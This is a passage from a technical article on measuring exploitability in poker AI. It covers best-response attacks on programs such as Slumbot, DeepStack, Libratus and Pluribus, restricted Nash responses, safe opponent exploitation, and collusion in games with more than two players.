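The bound can be far too low. Lisý and Bowling tried LBR on a player who always calls. With the usual stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR bet everything as soon as it was ahead and won only 34. When they made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49, and when they allowed it only to fold or call, it won nothing. Every version gives a valid lower bound, so researchers can try several and keep the highest.

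### The leading programs of 2016

The top three no-limit programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1, and each of their matches was decided by less than 24 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling used LBR to test Slumbot, Act1 and two older Hyperborean programs. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb per hand.

| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
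|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in every round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Lisý and Bowling put every program's exploitability above 3,180 mbb per hand with 97.5 per cent confidence. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand on average, because the forced bet is 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other. Against a worst-case opponent, each program would therefore lose more than four times as much as a player who always folds. At 3,180 mbb per hand, a stack of 200 big blinds would last about 63 hands.

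Most of the losses came from merging similar hands. Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to the bet sizes in Hyperborean 2014's abstraction, so the program never had to interpret an unfamiliar bet, and LBR still won 4,789 mbb per hand. Letting LBR use other sizes did not increase its winnings. However, a program that kept all hands distinct still lost heavily to bet sizes that its abstraction had left out.

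Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Slumbot wasn't necessarily more exploitable, because LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, and LBR may have missed larger weaknesses in Act1. But both bounds are more than a hundred times the margins that decided the competition.

Lisý and Bowling could not test Baby Tartanian8, the winner, before their deadline. They expected it to be highly exploitable because its designers, Brown and Sandholm, had removed much of the randomness from its strategy to save disk space. Brown and Sandholm ran into a similar problem when they removed rare actions from the last two rounds of Libratus's blueprint. The blueprint then beat Baby Tartanian8 by 18 mbb per hand instead of losing by 8. Although the margins of error overlap, they say the method generally helps against programs that don't adapt but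 makes the strategy more predictable and so more exploitable. They left the method out of the full Libratus for those rounds.

### DeepStack and the meaning of a failed attack

DeepStack, a no-limit program that a team from Alberta and Prague developed at about the same time as Libratus, did much better against LBR. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack* that the program works out a new strategy at each decision, using the actual cards and bets, instead of storing a complete one. A neural network estimates what each hand is worth beyond the point where the calculation stops. DeepStack beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after correcting for luck.

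The researchers ran four versions of LBR against DeepStack, varying the bet sizes LBR could use in each round. LBR lost every time, by between 383 and 775 mbb per hand. They also varied the bet sizes DeepStack considered, and LBR still lost by more than 350 mbb per hand. The same kind of attack had won thousands of mbb per hand from the abstraction-based programs.

That is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws LBR found in the older programs. Those flaws came mainly from merging hands, and DeepStack keeps all hands distinct when it chooses an action. But the test doesn't measure DeepStack's exploitability, because when LBR loses, its lower bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that DeepStack may still have flaws, and that the result shows only that finding them would take a more sophisticated search.

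LBR has failed to find a known weakness in a program. Lisý and Bowling ran it against the program that kept all hands distinct and limited it to the bet sizes in that program's abstraction. LBR lost 536 mbb per hand, while a full best response limited to the same bet sizes would have won 90. Both attackers faced the same strategy with the same options, so the gap of more than 600 came entirely from LBR's poor play.

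Moravčík and colleagues also proved a theorem about DeepStack's method. If the neural network's errors are smaller than ε and each calculation runs *T* iterations of CFR, then

$$\text{exploitability}\;<\;k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. The theorem requires the program to consider every legal bet. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes at most decisions, plus betting everything, and the researchers say that this voids the guarantee. So neither the theorem nor LBR sets an upper limit on how much the program that beat the professionals could lose.

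### Libratus was measured only in miniature

Brown and Sandholm computed the exploitability of Libratus's methods exactly, but only in scaled-down games with two or three betting rounds and at most three bet sizes. For the full game they reported match results against Baby Tartanian8 and the four professionals.

The table completes the previous section's comparison of solving methods, with exploitability in mbb per hand. The first three games test a single new calculation at the start of the last betting round. The last game tests responses to a bet size missing from the abstraction.

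| Test | No subgame solving | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round game | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round game | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Missing bet size | 1,465 (rounding) | 148 (nested) | 119 (nested) |

Safe solving removed at least three quarters of the exploitability in every test, but it left between about 10 and 119 mbb per hand. The standard for "essentially solved" in limit hold'em is 1 mbb per hand. Libratus's exploitability could be lower or higher than in these miniature games. The full game has far more situations in which to make mistakes, but Libratus also had a much more detailed blueprint and a supercomputer to work out its responses.

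### Trained exploiters and newer programs

Since 2017, researchers have developed stronger attackers than LBR. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing no-limit programs, includes an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat one opponent whose strategy stays fixed. The exploiter learns by trial and error, so it can discover plans that gain an advantage only after several actions, which LBR's one-step calculation misses.

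Timbers and colleagues combined this kind of training with search. In small games, their exploiter's winnings converged to the true exploitability. In larger games, the exploiter learned to beat both weak and strong programs, including an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play.

A trained exploiter still gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and that bound depends on how well the training went. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test on Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, exploiters won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The decline suggests Solly improved, but as the paper notes, a better exploiter might have won more.

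Many of the latest results for full no-limit hold'em come from matches against Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. That is a large margin, since strong professionals win around 50 mbb per hand. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) used a single graphics processor to train a program that chooses its bets from a continuous range instead of a fixed list. It played about as well as the latest version of Slumbot.

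Provost and colleagues describe GTO Wizard AI's strategy as having "close to zero exploitability", but beating Slumbot can't establish that. LBR won 4,020 mbb per hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot, about twenty times GTO Wizard AI's margin over a later version. An opponent can evidently beat Slumbot comfortably without exploiting most of its weaknesses, so a win over Slumbot is little evidence of how exploitable the winner is.

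Their tests of general-purpose language models have a similar limitation, which they acknowledge. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand to GTO Wizard AI. Such a match can reveal actions that a perfect player would never take, but not sensible actions taken too often or too rarely, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to exploit them. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an opponent who noticed could fold to its re-raises. The researchers therefore think the models are probably highly exploitable, more so than the match results show.

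Researchers still often measure exploitability exactly, but mostly in very small games. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with 288 information sets, about a trillionth as many as limit hold'em. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports best-response values for simple opponents in Leduc and Kuhn poker.

For programs that play full no-limit hold'em, the evidence consists of lower bounds on exploitability, failed attacks and match results. Showing that a program is nearly unexploitable would require an upper bound, which Bowling and colleagues had for Cepheus in limit hold'em. The designers of Libratus, DeepStack and GTO Wizard AI aimed for unexploitable play, but nobody has shown how close they came.

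## What does unexploitable play cost in winnings at the poker table?

Unexploitable play costs nothing against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. Such an opponent holds every strategy to the game value or less, and an equilibrium strategy always earns at least the game value, so no other strategy can win more. Unexploitable play costs winnings only when the opponent makes mistakes, because a player who adapts to exploit those mistakes could win more. Adapting is risky, since the opponent may change strategy or may have made the mistakes as bait.

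### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

The opponent from the earlier example throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, always throwing paper earns 0.25 points a round on average, while the uniform strategy earns nothing. A player can compromise by throwing paper with probability *p* and playing the uniform strategy otherwise, which earns 0.25*p* a round. If the opponent switches to always throwing scissors, the player loses *p* a round, because the uniform strategy still breaks even but the added paper throws all lose. The player therefore risks four points for every point of expected gain.

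A better compromise moves probability to paper only from scissors, the throw that does worst against this opponent. A player who throws rock a third of the time and paper two thirds earns about 0.167 a round on average and can lose at most 0.333. The simple mixture earns half as much with the same maximum loss.

| Strategy | Gain against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
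| Paper with weight ⅓, otherwise uniform | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

Nobody can do better than this at low risk. The player's average loss is the probability of paper minus that of rock against constant scissors, and the probability of rock minus that of scissors against constant paper. If neither loss may exceed *e*, the probability of paper can exceed that of scissors by at most 2*e*. The player earns a quarter of that difference from the rock-heavy opponent, so the gain is at most 0.5*e*. Once *e* reaches a third, the probability of scissors has fallen to zero, and each further unit of risk adds only an eighth of a unit of gain.

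A player can gain more by exploiting opponents if they accept being more exploitable themselves. Here the best possible gain rises steeply at first and then flattens as exploitability increases, so a player can get two thirds of the possible gain by taking a third of the maximum risk.

### Restricted Nash responses

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a practical way to trace this frontier in poker. The method starts with a model of the opponent that is probably not quite right, and alters the game to account for this. Before each hand, a hidden chance event forces the opponent to follow the model with probability *m*, and otherwise lets the opponent play freely. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this altered game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *m* is 0 and a best response to the model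 when *m* is 1. CFR can solve the altered game just as it solves the original.

If *ŷ* is the model, the player chooses *x* to maximise

$$m\,u(x,\hat y)+(1-m)\min_{y}u(x,y)\;=\;m\,u(x,\hat y)+(1-m)\bigl[v-\text{exploitability}(x)\bigr]$$

For any *m* above zero, a restricted Nash response *x* earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy of the same exploitability. If another strategy were no more exploitable than *x* but earned more against the model, its total would be higher, and *x* was chosen because no strategy has a higher total.

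In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent must follow the model in a fraction *m* of the rounds and can play freely in the rest. When *m* is below 2/3, the opponent can hide the preference for rock completely by throwing extra paper and scissors in the free rounds, so the player's best choice is still the uniform strategy. When *m* is between 2/3 and 8/9, the player throws rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. Above 8/9, the player always throws paper.

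Johanson and colleagues tested the method in heads-up limit hold'em against seven programs. To model each program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against a player who called and raised at random, and counted its actions in each situation of an abstraction. They then computed a best response to each model and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100 mbb per hand. The table gives winnings in mbb per hand for four of the seven programs. The averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium program, which itself averaged 56 mbb per hand.

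| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response to this opponent | Restricted response to this opponent | Average of that best response | Average of that restricted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program won only about 4 per cent of what a best response won from A60 and A80, which were failed experiments with serious flaws. Against S1399, a much sounder program, it won more than half of what a best response won. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2024) likewise describes equilibrium play as overly conservative against weak opponents. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand from its weakest visitors, a large win by human standards, but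 a strategy aimed at those visitors might have won several times as much.

Best responses did badly against programs other than the ones they were computed to beat. The best response to A80 lost to every other program, including 557 mbb per hand to A60. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and abstraction and differed only in how long the algorithm had run, yet the best response to S1399 won 75 mbb per hand from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239.

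A restricted response can win less than near-equilibrium play when its model of the opponent is wrong. Against the seven programs other than A80, the restricted response to A80 averaged about 11 mbb per hand, while the near-equilibrium program averaged 58. The limit of 100 on exploitability applies only within the abstraction. Exploitability in the full game was probably much higher, as it was for other abstraction-based programs of that time.

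A program can lose less when its model of an opponent is wrong by switching between several responses as results come in. Johanson and colleagues combined four restricted responses in this way and played 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that they had never modelled. The combination won more than the near-equilibrium program, while a combination of four best responses performed poorly.

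The greater obstacle is the amount of data needed. Even the million hands that were enough for a reasonable response are more than eight times the number Libratus played in its whole match against the professionals. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) still describes the effectiveness of opponent modelling in such games as "quite limited".

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

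A restricted Nash response can average less than the game value if the opponent differs from the model. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) studies how to exploit opponents while still averaging at least the game value. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy and later risks only the winnings already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the 1 and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so calling gives away a chip whatever the opponent holds. The opponent can then risk that chip, perhaps by playing a strategy with an exploitability of 0.05 chips per hand for the next 20 hands. Even if the first player finds the best reply at once, the opponent still averages at least the game value overall.

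A lucky win doesn't make it safe to play predictably afterward. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player throws uniformly at random in the first round, then throws paper in the second if they won the first and uniformly at random if they didn't. An opponent who knows this plan will throw scissors after losing the first round. The first round averages zero, but one time in three the player wins it and then loses a point in the second, so the plan loses a third of a point on average.

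Safe exploitation can never begin in rock-paper-scissors, because no throw loses on average against the uniform strategy. In poker, some mistakes do lose money on average, but they can be hard to recognise. Opponents usually fold without showing their cards, so the player often cannot tell whether a fold was a mistake.

The method also assumes that the player has an equilibrium strategy to start from. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) notes that this requirement has limited successful applications to small games, and extends the idea to strategies that are only approximately in equilibrium. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the traditional standard of safety is too strict for programs that are exploitable anyway. It proposes adaptation safety, which requires only that attempts to exploit an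 opponent don't make the program more exploitable than it already was. This standard is more practical in large games, but it guarantees little if the original program was highly exploitable.

### Certified and learned exploitation

A program can also calculate the risk of a strategy before playing it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* describes a method that starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in broad types of situation. It treats a frequency as a mistake only when the confidence interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. It then models the opponent using the smallest deviation that the interval allows.

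The program uses this model to compute restricted responses with various values of *m*. It uses a variant from Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that makes the chance decision afresh in each situation instead of once per hand. The program then calculates each candidate's exact exploitability and plays the candidate only if that figure is within a budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in the main test. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it cannot raise its exploitability above the budget.

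The main test used 24 artificial opponents in Leduc hold'em. Half made one or two glaring errors, and the others deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. By the last fifth of an 800-hand match, the program was winning 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play would have. A best response would have won 1.169 more. The program gained reliably against 13 of the 24.

For comparison, the researchers modelled opponents the same way but chose at random, before each hand, between equilibrium play and a best response to the model. This gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but its exploitability reached 2.04, almost 14 times the budget. The mixture of paper and uniform play likewise took on more risk than its gains required.

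The budget greatly reduced losses against opponents who adapted. Against one who played a best response on every hand, the program lost about 0.014 chips per hand on average, compared with 1.79 for a version without the budget. Against one who first played badly as bait and then switched to a best response, it lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. Slight, widespread errors were much harder to exploit. In a separate test with a more sensitive detector, the program began to exploit only one of 12 such opponents within 800 hands, and seven within 5,000.

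The method requires an exact best-response calculation over the whole game, which is possible in Leduc but not in no-limit hold'em. StratFormer, the neural network that Caen and colleagues trained on 50 artificial opponents, needed this calculation for training but doesn't need it during play. The network first learned to predict opponents' actions while it played an equilibrium strategy. It then learned to imitate best responses, staying closer to equilibrium against less exploitable opponents.

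Against 12 new opponents in Leduc, StratFormer won an average of 106 mbb per hand more than an equilibrium strategy did. Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom the margin was 821. The average margin against the other 11 was 41. StratFormer did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four opponents. It fell furthest short, by 171, against a player who called somewhat too often, apparently because the network bluffed too much.

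StratFormer's exploitability is unknown because it wasn't tested against a worst-case opponent. Caen and colleagues describe it as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it did only 50 mbb per hand worse than an equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium opponent, but such an opponent doesn't adapt to punish weaknesses.

### When the safer program does worse

Among strong programs, a less exploitable strategy can also lose to a more exploitable one, or do worse than it against the same opponent. Slumbot's win over Act1 in the 2016 competition is a weak example. LBR, the one-step-ahead attacker, found larger weaknesses in Slumbot than in Act1, and Lisý and Bowling conclude that such measurements may not predict match results. However, one version of LBR won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot, so it isn't clear which program was more exploitable. The published competition averages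 also imply that Slumbot won by only roughly 10 mbb per hand, which is probably within the margin of error.

Removing rare actions from Libratus's blueprint gives a more direct comparison, because the same strategy played Baby Tartanian8 with and without that one change. Its result rose from −8 ± 15 to +18 ± 21 mbb per hand. The intervals overlap, and if the two matches were independent, the improvement of 26 has a margin of error of about 26.

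Brown and Sandholm didn't measure how much more exploitable the change made the blueprint. They explain that many of the rare actions probably remained only because the calculation had not run long enough to eliminate them. The change may therefore have removed real errors as well as useful unpredictability, so some of the improvement may have come without any loss of safety.

Safe subgame solving recalculates part of a hand without giving the opponent a new way to win. Researchers had known such methods for three years before Libratus, but Brown and Sandholm report that nobody used them in practice because they did significantly worse head to head than unsafe solving. The early methods were too conservative because they lacked Libratus's realistic estimates of what each hand could earn and its reduced weight on hands that a sensible opponent would have folded.

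With these refinements, and with the rare actions left in for the last two rounds, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand, a better result than either version of the blueprint achieved. Much of the earlier cost of safe solving therefore came from crude methods rather than from safety itself.

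## What is left of the guarantee with more than two players?

A third player removes most of the guarantee, even when the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each pick heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, nobody wins or loses. Otherwise, the odd one out collects 1 from each of the other two.

If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time, gaining 2, and loses 1 to another player half the time. Everyone averages 0, and nobody can improve on that by changing only their own choice, so this is an equilibrium.

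Suppose the second player always picks heads and the third always picks tails. The first player has to match one of them and pay 1 to the other, so they lose 1 every round whichever side they pick. If the first player still tosses a fair coin, this is an equilibrium too. The other two average 0.5 each, and either of them would average −0.5 if they switched sides to match the other.

The first player tosses a fair coin in both equilibria, but averages 0 in one and −1 in the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, both results would have to equal the game value. The payoff formula shows what has changed. Count heads as +1 and tails as −1, and call the three choices *x*, *y* and *z*. The first player's payoff is

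$$u_1\;=\;yz\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,x\,(y+z)$$

A fair coin makes the second term average zero, which leaves *yz*. This is +1 when the other two players match and −1 when they differ, and the first player cannot affect it.

### Equilibria that do not fit together

Players who each compute an equilibrium separately can also end up with strategies that together are not an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand game. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) gives the full rules. Three sellers each choose one of 12 spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. Customers go to the nearest stand, so a seller with a spot to herself earns the sum of the distances to the next stand on each side. The three sellers' earnings always total 24. If two share a spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share, they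 earn 8 each.

Sellers at 4, 8 and 12 o'clock earn 8 each, and none of them can earn more by moving. The same is true at 1, 5 and 9, or at 3, 7 and 11. Suppose Alice computes the first of these equilibria and goes to 12, Bob computes the second and goes to 1, and Candy computes the third and goes to 11. Alice is between the other two and earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game, while they earn 11 each. She could have earned 10 by moving to 6 o'clock. All three followed an equilibrium strategy, but the combination is not an equilibrium.

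Zinkevich and colleagues ran two competitions for programs that play this game, each with nine teams and 100 rounds per game. In an earlier trial tournament, a program that never moved had won against several sophisticated ones. A stand that never moves is easy to cooperate with, because another seller can set up on the opposite side of the island, which leaves the third seller with 6. Two programs stood opposite each other in 68 per cent of rounds in the first competition and 97 per cent in the second, compared with 23 per cent for random play. Although one seller's gain was always somebody else's loss, the final ranking depended on how often a program cooperated and how much it earned while doing so.

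### The security level and collusion

A player can still work out a security level, the average result that the most cautious strategy guarantees. In the Lemonade Stand game it is 6, and choosing a spot at random achieves it. If the other two stands are at different spots, *d* steps apart, random choice earns an average of

$$6+\frac{(d-6)^2}{6}$$

which is lowest when they are directly opposite each other. Two rivals who stand opposite each other hold the third seller to 6 wherever she goes, so no strategy can guarantee more. The average seller earns 8, so the guarantee is worth a quarter less than an equal share.

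In the odd-one-out game, the security level is −1, which is the worst possible payoff, so every strategy meets it and none guarantees more. Measured against this level, always picking heads is as unexploitable as tossing a fair coin, so exploitability can't be used to judge which strategy is better.

The security level is this low because it must hold even if all the other players work together. In a three-player game, the strategies that most harm one player may require the other two to cooperate, and the better those two can coordinate, the less the third can guarantee.

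*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much collusion by two players hurts a third in small poker games. The two colluders share their winnings and agree on a plan before each hand, but during the hand they can communicate only through their bets. Treating them as a single opponent makes the game zero-sum between two sides, so the lone player again has an exact security level, which the table gives in units per hand.

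| Three-player game | Lone player acts first | Lone player acts second | Lone player acts third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 ranks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 ranks | −0.038 | −0.027 | +0.042 |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | −0.066 | −0.038 | +0.014 |
| Leduc hold'em, 4 ranks, one raise | −0.142 | −0.142 | −0.085 |
| Leduc hold'em, 3 ranks, one raise | −0.277 | −0.345 | −0.293 |
| Leduc hold'em, 2 ranks, two raises | −0.836 | −0.971 | −0.836 |

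Three equally good players who rotated seats and didn't collude would each average zero. In the last game, a player facing two colluders can guarantee only about −0.88.

A team can collude well with a simple scheme. In the same game, when the lone player acts first, a team can secure 0.245 units per hand with one fixed plan in which only one member randomises. A team that secretly picks one of three such plans before each hand can secure 0.798, close to the maximum of 0.836. Colluders who also showed each other their cards could win at least as much. An earlier paper, *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, suggests the same model for bidders who secretly cooperate in an auction and for allies in war who can't communicate during a battle.

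### How Pluribus works

Because of these problems, Brown and Sandholm set out to build a six-player poker program that would consistently beat human players, including elite professionals, rather than to find an equilibrium or any other game-theoretic solution.

Pluribus starts from a blueprint, as Libratus did. Brown and Sandholm computed the Pluribus blueprint with a form of CFR, having copies of the program play each other in all six seats. This took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Renting the server for that long would have cost about $144. The Libratus blueprint took roughly 240 times as many core hours.

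Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first betting round, then computes a more detailed strategy during play. Solving to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, takes too much computation with six players, so Pluribus searches only part of the way ahead. The value of a hand at the point where the search stops depends on how everyone plays from there.

In its calculations, Pluribus lets each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A plan that works only if opponents stick to the blueprint will do badly when one of them switches, so Pluribus favours plans that work well against all four. It also works out what it would do with every possible hand before acting on its actual cards, which keeps its bets from revealing too much about them.

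With six players, CFR no longer guarantees an equilibrium, but it still guarantees two weaker things. In the long run, no single fixed strategy would have done better against the opponents met in training, and the algorithm stops using actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players sensibly do. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) point out in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that the second guarantee rules out little in full Texas hold'em, because such actions are rare there.

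The first guarantee doesn't extend to new opponents. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that when copies of a program learn together, they can come to depend on each other's habits. A copy that then plays new opponents loses whatever it gained from relying on those habits.

Libratus plays close to an equilibrium, but Brown and Sandholm do not claim that Pluribus does. Their case for Pluribus rests on its results against people. The player with the fair coin had an equilibrium strategy and could still be beaten, so even an exact equilibrium strategy would not make Pluribus unbeatable.

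### What the matches tested

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction that removes much of the luck, Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm report a one-tailed p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95 per cent interval would run from about −1 to 97, so Pluribus was probably the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

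In the second experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost only 5 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 10, so he may have been as good as the program. His result lowered the average loss to 23 mbb per hand, with a standard error of about 10 if the three matches were independent.

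The second experiment comes closer to a test of equilibrium. If six copies of Pluribus were in equilibrium, nobody could replace one of them and profit on average over all the seats. A human who clearly beat the five remaining copies would have shown that they were not in equilibrium. None did, but as with LBR's failed attack on DeepStack, this doesn't prove that every other attack would fail.

Neither experiment shows how Pluribus would do against opponents who had studied it at length. Facebook AI argues that thousands of hands over several days gave the professionals ample time to find weaknesses and adapt. But professionals in the first Pluribus experiment played fewer than 4,000 hands each on average, while the four who faced Libratus played 30,000 each and worked together. More time might have mattered, because Pluribus never adapts to its opponents and so would not have corrected a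 weakness they found. Brown and Sandholm themselves note that people learned to beat AI programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after gaining experience against them.

The experiments also didn't test Pluribus against players who cooperate. The professionals knew each other only by aliases and competed for shares of a $50,000 prize, so they had little opportunity or reason to team up. In the second experiment, the five copies couldn't deliberately collude against the human, since Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are. Facebook AI acknowledges that poker players have few chances to communicate and collude, and that the same approach may not work in every setting with several participants.

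### Why self-play can still succeed

Six-player hold'em may be a favourable case. As *Beyond Reasoning* points out, most players fold in the first betting round, which often leaves only two in the hand. Those two are competing for chips already in the pot, so from then on one player's gain is the other's loss, as in two-player poker.

MacQueen and Wright develop a more general explanation. If a game with *n* players splits into separate two-player contests, so that each player's result is the sum of their results against each rival, then rivals can't do more harm by coordinating than by acting separately.

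This alone is not enough. In one example, two players are attacking each other, so a third can safely relax. If both turn on the third player at once, that player loses to both. The third player's strategy therefore has to be sound against each rival separately.

If a game's payoffs are within δ of a game that splits in this way, and nobody at its equilibria could gain more than γ in any one of the two-player contests, then new opponents can reduce a self-taught player's average result by at most

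$$(n-1)\gamma+2\delta$$

MacQueen and Wright estimated both numbers for three-player Leduc hold'em, using only strategies that a version of CFR learned through self-play. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which puts the limit at about 0.026 units per hand. This limit covers only opponents who learned in the same way. In the Leduc games above, whose rules differed somewhat, the lone player could lose between 0.085 and 0.971 against two colluders. MacQueen and Wright suspect that good players of full hold'em also stay within a part of the game that nearly splits into two-player contests, but hold'em is too large for them to check.

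Self-play has worked less well in other games. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program for the board game Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances. DORA did well against copies of itself and poorly against programs that played more like people.

An exact equilibrium strategy can also do well in practice. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a fourth card to the two-player game. The game has infinitely many equilibria, so they chose a strategy with the best worst-case result, assuming the other players also followed equilibria from the same known family. It then played against ten programs that students had written for a class, with methods ranging from simple rules to neural networks.

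The equilibrium strategy finished first, with total winnings about 11 per cent higher than the runner-up's. This result didn't require any of the students' programs to play close to equilibrium. But the game is tiny, and one program lost nearly three times as much as any other, so the ranking partly reflects which programs won the most from the weakest one. Ganzfried and colleagues caution that the result might not carry over to other games.

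Solly, the Liar's Poker program, played against humans and trained exploiters in a three-player game where everyone stays involved to the end. Players take turns making higher claims about how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, until everyone else challenges the latest claim. Against two former Wall Street players, Solly won 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15. That sample is too small to show that Solly was better than they were.

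The exploiters' results are more informative. They won about 0.25 units per round against two fixed copies of Solly, with similar winnings in every seat. Three copies of Solly would average zero over the three seats, so a player can gain by switching from Solly to an exploiter, which means Solly is not in equilibrium with itself. Each exploiter worked alone, and two that cooperated might have won more.

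One preliminary test in *Beyond Reasoning* hints at this. Solly had beaten o3, a language model from OpenAI, by 9 units per 100 hands in the two-player game. When Solly played two copies of o3 at once, it lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one copy won 15 and the other lost 12. Solly's loss is small and may be due to chance, but the researchers think the copies benefited from "a subtle form of collusion". The copies had not agreed to cooperate, but both bid according to the odds and never bluffed, so each copy's bids revealed its hand, and the other treated those bids as accurate.

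## Which parts of the definition are missing in an open-ended conflict?

The definition of exploitability assumes two players. Six-player poker breaks that condition, but its legal actions and payoffs are still known in advance. An open-ended conflict, which lacks a fixed and known set of moves, payoffs and participants or a known end, can break several conditions at once. War, cyber conflict and bargaining all do so to some degree. Depending on which conditions are missing, exploitability is either impossible to define, defined but impossible for anyone involved to calculate, or easy to calculate but useless.

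### Moves that nobody listed

Calculating exploitability requires a complete list of the opponent's actions. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth throw, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Suppose only the opponent may throw the well, and the player has never heard of it.

The player uses the uniform strategy, which is unexploitable in the ordinary game. Against an opponent who always throws the well, rock and scissors lose and paper wins, so the player loses an average of 1/3 of a point a round.

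Part of that loss was unavoidable. A player who knew about the well would throw rock 3/9 of the time, paper 4/9 and scissors 2/9. This strategy loses 1/9 of a point a round against constant paper, constant scissors or constant well, and no strategy has a better worst case. The game value is therefore −1/9, and the exploitability of the uniform strategy is

$$-\tfrac{1}{9}-\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)=\tfrac{2}{9}$$

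Even a perfect player loses 1/9 of a point because the opponent has an extra option, the well. A player who has never heard of the well loses another 2/9 and can't calculate either number.

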